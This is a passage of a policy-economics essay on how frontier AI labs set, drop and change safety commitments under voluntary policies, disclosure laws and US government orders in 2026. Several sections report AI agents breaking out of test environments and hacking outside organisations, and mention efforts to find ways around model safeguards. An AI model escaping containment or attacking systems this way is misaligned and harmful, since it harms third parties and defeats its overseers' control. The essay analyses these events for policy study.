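Both of Amodei's reasons in September concern events after February, so new information is the most straightforward explanation for that move. Amodei also argued that delay had become more useful. Slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers could learn a great deal from current models. In Gan's terms, the value of a month was close to zero in 2023 and has since risen.

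The new information in February was about Anthropic's policy itself. Anthropic had learned that its tests left a wide grey area and that its higher safety levels were out of reach. This is a good reason to replace the thresholds, but it doesn't determine what should replace them. A lab that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could just as well become more cautious, as Anthropic did when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025 without proof that the safeguards were necessary. Anthropic's decision to drop the pause also depended on the judgment that stopping alone would do little good.

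Public statements suggest that Anthropic's view of the danger changed between the two moves. In February Karnofsky did not think the catastrophic risk from current AI systems was high, and in September Amodei warned of a takeover of the internet within a year. But the two may have disagreed all along. Anthropic's risk reports, one published with version 3.0 and another in August, could provide a better comparison. If the company's estimates rose between those reports, they rose before Amodei had to defend a public position. Redactions limit how much outsiders can learn from the reports.

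### Did different people decide?

Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, needed about a year to get version 3.0 through the company's approval procedure, which helps explain why a change he wanted in early 2025 came in 2026. The procedure may also explain why the company and the policy's drafter give different reasons for the change, since the several people who must approve a policy can each support it for a different reason.

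In September Amodei could move much faster as one person, publishing the essay under his own name and using it to commit the company to admitting evaluators. The July statement had 533 signatures from Anthropic, so he could expect many employees to support him, but nothing public shows whether they persuaded him or he persuaded them.

However, the procedure could explain a reversal only if it changed between February and September, and there is no public sign that it did. Amodei was chief executive throughout. Anthropic has not published the board's minutes, which could show whether directors who had reluctantly accepted version 3.0 later gained influence.

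The speed of the other labs' replies is a reason not to treat them as company decisions, since an hour is too short for a board to review a slowdown. Basu notes that on the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman's agreement with Amodei does not show how OpenAI would resolve such a disagreement next time.

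### Did preferences change?

The February decision could be a case of time inconsistency, like that of the board with two directors, which approved a pause a year ahead and rejected it when the date came. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, so the promised pause was getting closer when the company dropped it.

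But that board would still have promised a pause for the following year. Anthropic stopped promising a pause at any date but kept the safeguards it was already paying for. A company biased towards the present would more naturally cut today's costs and make generous promises about the future. Anthropic may have foreseen that it would break the promise, in which case dropping it early was more honest. Amador and colleagues recommend that a decision-maker who expects both temptation and useful information commit to a minimum and stay free to choose anything above it. Version 3.0 resembles this arrangement, although Anthropic set most of its minimum at what it already did.

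The September move would suit a present-biased lab, because agreeing to a future slowdown requires no sacrifice until the details are settled, but it would suit a patient lab equally well. Amodei attributes the change to evidence rather than different values, and no public record contradicts this. Outsiders would have more reason to suspect unstable preferences if a lab agreed in principle and then rejected every specific date, unless its estimates of the danger had fallen in the meantime.

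### Shares, incumbents and the threat of a law

All of these explanations are compatible with the labs acting in their own interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the race to slow down. A limit that slows every lab equally leaves the leader in front, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. Rules on audits and evaluators can also favour incumbents, since a compliance cost of 10 is 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns 1,000 but 20 percent for one that earns 50.

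The other labs' agreement is evidence against a purely commercial motive, because labs that are behind have less to gain from keeping the current ranking in place. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, so that it could make safety decisions with confidence. But according to Basu, OpenAI was at the same time seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the delay did not cut it off from new money. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of whether Anthropic was sincere, because companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks.

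Amodei replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that a leading company can also pull the others towards better practices. For example, when a recruit joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Karnofsky adds that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, because nobody can accuse it of trying to avoid defeat.

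Both moves fit the idea that political pressure influences voluntary commitments. In the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, companies do more voluntarily when the public can more easily get a law passed. In February Anthropic saw little chance of strong federal rules and promised less. By September an election was 51 days away and members of Congress were pressing for a vote on AI. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it had not chosen. The government had also restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI over the summer with few published rules, which gave both companies a reason to prefer predictable rules.

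Amodei asked for a law in November, which a company that only wanted to prevent one would not do. A company might still ask for one if it expected a law anyway and wanted to influence the text. Anthropic's response to a bill that would reduce its lead, for instance by limiting only the most capable lab until others caught up, would be better evidence of its motives than any essay. Support for such a bill would be hard to explain by commercial interest. Opposition would prove less, because Anthropic could also object that the bill would let less careful developers take the lead.

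## Release decisions under new laws and government orders

Labs can't rewrite laws and government orders the way they can rewrite their own promises. Since 2025, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have required frontier labs to disclose more about safety. In 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit a launch. Both labs also paused some training in August 2026, which is a useful comparison because no new rule required it.

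### Three sets of disclosure rules

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. Most of SB 53's requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is very similar. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how, and developers that don't sign it must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

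| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model | Much the same | Assess and reduce severe risks, and send the framework and model reports to the regulator |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
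| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for a frontier lab. Anthropic spent an average of more than $1 million on compute every half hour in the second quarter of 2026. In the one-lab example, reducing the fine from 400 to 1 lowers the best s from 0.4 to 0.001. Publishing a document costs little, so the model predicts that labs will publish what the law requires and barely change their safety work. The maximum European fine is much larger. A company with $50 billion in sales could owe $1.5 billion. With the same cost of safety, it would choose maximum safety once q, the strictness of enforcement, reached about 7 percent.

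Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole European code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. The fines can't explain this split, because the Act applies to all these companies whether they sign or not. Signing required less new work from labs that already had written safety policies, but Meta had one too.

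### New documents or new practice?

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect. It keeps this document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. The separation matters because California can fine a lab for failing to follow the framework it publishes under the law. A lab can still revise that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes labs follow their current framework but doesn't set a required level of safety.

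Such a law gives labs a reason to promise less. A lab that usually reaches s = 0.6 but sometimes falls to 0.5 can avoid fines by promising only 0.5. Vague wording also helps labs avoid fines. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

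It is harder to tell whether the laws changed what labs do, because outside assessors mostly grade documents. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident offers some evidence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the European duties had applied for almost a year and California's for over six months. Yet OpenAI reports that its monitoring had not covered all training runs in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring after the incident. The laws did not explicitly require this monitoring, so the gap does not prove a violation, but the incident changed OpenAI's practice more visibly than the disclosure rules had.

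Disclosure could still support the mutual pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, but California's law does little to help labs notice when a rival speeds up. Under the law, labs publish reports when they release a model, but they send summaries of the risks from unreleased models to a state office.

### Enforcement begins in Europe

The European duties applied for a year before the Commission could investigate developers, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). On August 2, 2026, q rose from zero while the duties stayed the same. The one-lab formula predicts more safety as a result, but labs had long known the date and needed months to build safeguards, so much of any response should have come before August.

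The first test involved the summer's security breaches, which included OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gaining access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The first requests to leading developers covered security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people use models.

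Both labs replied with more information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies as of December 6, and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The public record does not show that the requests led either lab to add a safeguard.

The AI Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks, but legal experts doubt that the law covers them. If it doesn't, a lab has a legal reason to make its products safer but not its internal tests. Limited staff at the EU AI Office could also keep q low. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended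 at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

OpenAI announced major security changes 16 days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It attributes the changes to the Hugging Face incident and to the growing abilities of its models, and it had begun restricting its research systems immediately after the incident. A researcher who compared the labs' security in July and September could therefore easily overestimate the effect of enforcement.

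### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

American policy changed faster and with less warning:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order on early government access to frontier models |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both |
| June 26 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
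| July 1 | Anthropic's models return |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |

Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order told security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was covered. Companies could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before release. The order also stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this the order's most important clause.

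Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may sell or send abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had found only minor, known security flaws that other public models could also find.

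An enforceable ban leaves a lab little choice, so almost any theory of lab behavior predicts that Anthropic would comply. It is harder to predict whether a lab will do more than an order requires. This order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic turned off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. A narrower response would presumably have required checking each user's nationality.

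The withdrawal is not evidence that Anthropic had come to consider the models unsafe. It called the order a misunderstanding and defended its safeguards. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had helped to test those safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. Export-control law was a poor fit for the order, according to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, but Anthropic complied and worked to restore access. A lawsuit might have taken much longer than the 19 days the models were unavailable.

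Labs also had to guess why the government had acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a finding by Amazon had apparently prompted the order, and calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Transformer could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. A lab that believed safety was the reason would strengthen its safeguards, while one that believed it was dislike might spend the money on better relations with the White House.

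### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners and shared their names with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* states that it did so at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the release to about 20 partners.

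We can estimate when accepting such a request would make commercial sense. Suppose every day of a full launch is worth the same amount and a limited launch is worth nothing. OpenAI then lost 12 days' worth of a full launch between June 26 and July 8. The expected loss from refusing would have been larger if refusing carried more than about a 63 percent chance of a withdrawal as long as Anthropic's, which lasted 19 days. But Anthropic's models were still offline on June 26, so OpenAI could not yet know how long that withdrawal would last. If OpenAI feared a withdrawal of 60 days, the threshold would have been 20 percent.

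OpenAI's limited release has possible explanations besides fear of an order. A source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). According to The Information, Altman told staff that the limited preview was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. OpenAI also said it was releasing the model in phases for safety, because its tests could not capture every way people might use it. Anthropic had limited an earlier Mythos model to selected partners in April, before the executive order.

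OpenAI's own rules don't explain the restriction, because the company had concluded that GPT-5.6 did not reach the "critical" level of cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework. It did slow work on Astra in August because that model might reach the level.

The request mostly affected who could use GPT-5.6, and there is no sign that it led OpenAI to build new safeguards. By launch day, the company had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip, to search automatically for ways around the model's protections. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million. Release dates alone would therefore suggest that OpenAI had become more cautious, even though this part of its safety budget might show no response to the request.

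### Is the voluntary system a licence?

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He points out that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether it prevents labs from sharing models with other governments.

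In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the government's actions together amount to licensing, though no single step created a licence. The government restricted Anthropic's models, asked OpenAI to delay a full launch, and then cleared that launch. Conner thinks OpenAI certainly took note of what had happened to Anthropic, even if it agreed to the delay voluntarily.

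Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI describes its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. The best test of whether the system is voluntary in practice would be for a lab to refuse a request, release its model anyway, and face no consequences. Labs are less likely to try this if they fear what would happen when they refuse.

The European Commission can demand access to models for evaluation, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If the American framework forbids sharing models with foreign governments, a lab might have to choose between breaking a European law and ignoring an American rule that the public can't read.

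### The Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon also pressed Anthropic to drop two of its restrictions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on February 26, and in early March the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk and ordered its products removed within 180 days.

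The designation rested on two laws, and courts reached opposite conclusions about them. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November Morse expected the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,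 2026).

In the one-lab example, officials who punish caution at a cost of 20s lower the best safety level from 0.4 to 0.2. Anthropic instead kept both restrictions. The formula can account for this if, for example, employees would also impose a cost of 20(1 − s), because the two pressures then cancel out and s stays at 0.4. Anthropic may also have expected to win in court, or thought that its reputation with other customers was worth more than the contracts. Its leaders may also have considered the two uses wrong. The public record doesn't show which of these explanations are correct.

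Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, without the old promise to pause, on the same day that Hegseth met Amodei. The timing is probably a coincidence, because the internal debate over the policy had lasted a year. Within three days, however, Anthropic gave up one safety promise and defended two others at considerable cost to its business. Its leaders could have made both decisions with the same preferences if they expected a pause to threaten the whole business and the dispute to threaten only part of it. A single measure of how much a lab cares about safety would not capture this difference.

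### A pause without a new rule

OpenAI has confirmed that it paused some training in the summer, although no new law or order required it to. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning came later. Engineers had to move many tasks involving Astra to more isolated systems before restarting them, and safety research had priority. Safety research may therefore have used a larger share of the running compute during the delay, even if OpenAI assigned it no extra chips.

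Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. In April, before the June order or the summer's incidents became public, it had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work.

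If the fine and its enforcement stay the same, the one-lab formula predicts that safety will change only if the lab's beliefs or costs do. The incidents could have changed both, because they showed that agents could leave a test environment and attack other companies. A lab could then expect more lawsuits, lost customers and harm to its own systems. If the expected cost of a shortfall doubled, the lab would respond as it would to a doubled fine.

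Several other pressures arrived at about the same time:

- **Employees.** Some people in the industry credited the July letter about slowing AI development. But the incidents helped to prompt the letter, and OpenAI's first restrictions came immediately after its incident.
- **Investors.** Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares and may have wanted to reassure buyers. This could explain why they publicised the pauses better than why they accepted the delays.
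- **Expected regulation.** European enforcement began on August 2, and the June orders had shown that Washington could act without warning. A voluntary pause might have made another intervention less likely.
- **Each other.** Anthropic announced its pause about two weeks after OpenAI did, but the announcement dates don't show which lab paused first.

Laws may still matter as much as accidents. The disclosure rules never required labs to stop training, and lawmakers have not yet had time to respond to the incidents with rules that do. The pauses were temporary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that they were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

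### How unpredictable enforcement affects planning

In the one-lab example, uncertainty about a fine does not by itself change the lab's choice of s. A lab that thinks fines of 200 and 600 are equally likely chooses the same s = 0.4 as a lab that is sure the fine will be 400. It matters much more whether the lab can lower its risk of a penalty by being safer.

Suppose a model would earn 45, and besides the usual fine, the government might withdraw it after release at a cost of 150 to the lab:

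| Chance of withdrawal | Best s if the lab releases | Total expected cost | Does the lab release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 32 | Yes |
| 10 percent, whatever the safeguards | 0.4 | 47 | No |
| 10 percent with no safeguards, falling to zero at maximum safety | 0.55 | 40 | Yes |

In the second row, the threat stops the release but gives the lab no reason to add safeguards. In the third, the threat depends on how safe the model is, so the lab makes the model safer and still releases it. Anthropic essentially complained that the June order put it in the second row. It argued that every lab's safeguards had narrow gaps, so withdrawing models over such gaps would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every company.

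Uncertainty can also delay safety work. Suppose the government will require one of two safeguards, each equally likely, and each costs 20. If the lab waits to find out which, the late launch costs another 15:

| What the lab does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Builds the right safeguard because it knows the rule | 20 |
| Waits for the decision, then builds | 35 |
| Builds one now and the other later if necessary | 37.5 |
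| Builds both now | 40 |

When companies don't know what a government will require, their least expensive choice is to wait before adding safeguards. A government that keeps its requirements secret could therefore delay safeguards, even if it intends to be strict. One possible advantage of secrecy is that labs can't train a model to pass a test they haven't seen. But the government could keep the test questions secret while publishing which models it reviews, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal.

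Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning about discouraging tests applies here too. If a model can be taken off the market because of a report about one weakness, labs have a reason to look less hard for such weaknesses and to share fewer of the ones they find.

New laws and government orders affected releases but did not stop them. OpenAI released Astra less than three months after the order to Anthropic, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September after a safety shortfall. But outsiders can't tell which models labs would have released earlier under clearer rules.

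### Why executives began asking for rules

Many technology investors supported Trump in 2024 because they expected less regulation. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late June 2026, executives at frontier labs were telling Politico that the administration's improvised approach did more damage than anything President Biden had proposed. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" that shaped the industry without stating the rules.

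The executives' general view of regulation may not have changed between 2024, when the alternative to rules was few restrictions, and 2026, when it was sudden orders. In the example with two safeguards, a lab that faces an unknown requirement expects to pay 35. It would prefer any published rule that costs less than that, including one that costs 30, even though it would have opposed the same rule when the alternative was no requirement.

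In October, investors and company founders at a San Francisco event welcomed the White House's preference for letting companies police themselves, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Most startups have no frontier model for the government to withdraw, so they would bear some of the cost of new rules and gain little from predictable enforcement. Large labs, like incumbents in other industries, also have a reason to support rules even when enforcement is predictable, because rules can hold back smaller competitors.

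In public, the labs asked for changes to the procedure more than to the strictness of the standard. OpenAI asked for a repeatable process for future releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Lawmakers can't tell from these statements how much extra safety work either company would accept.
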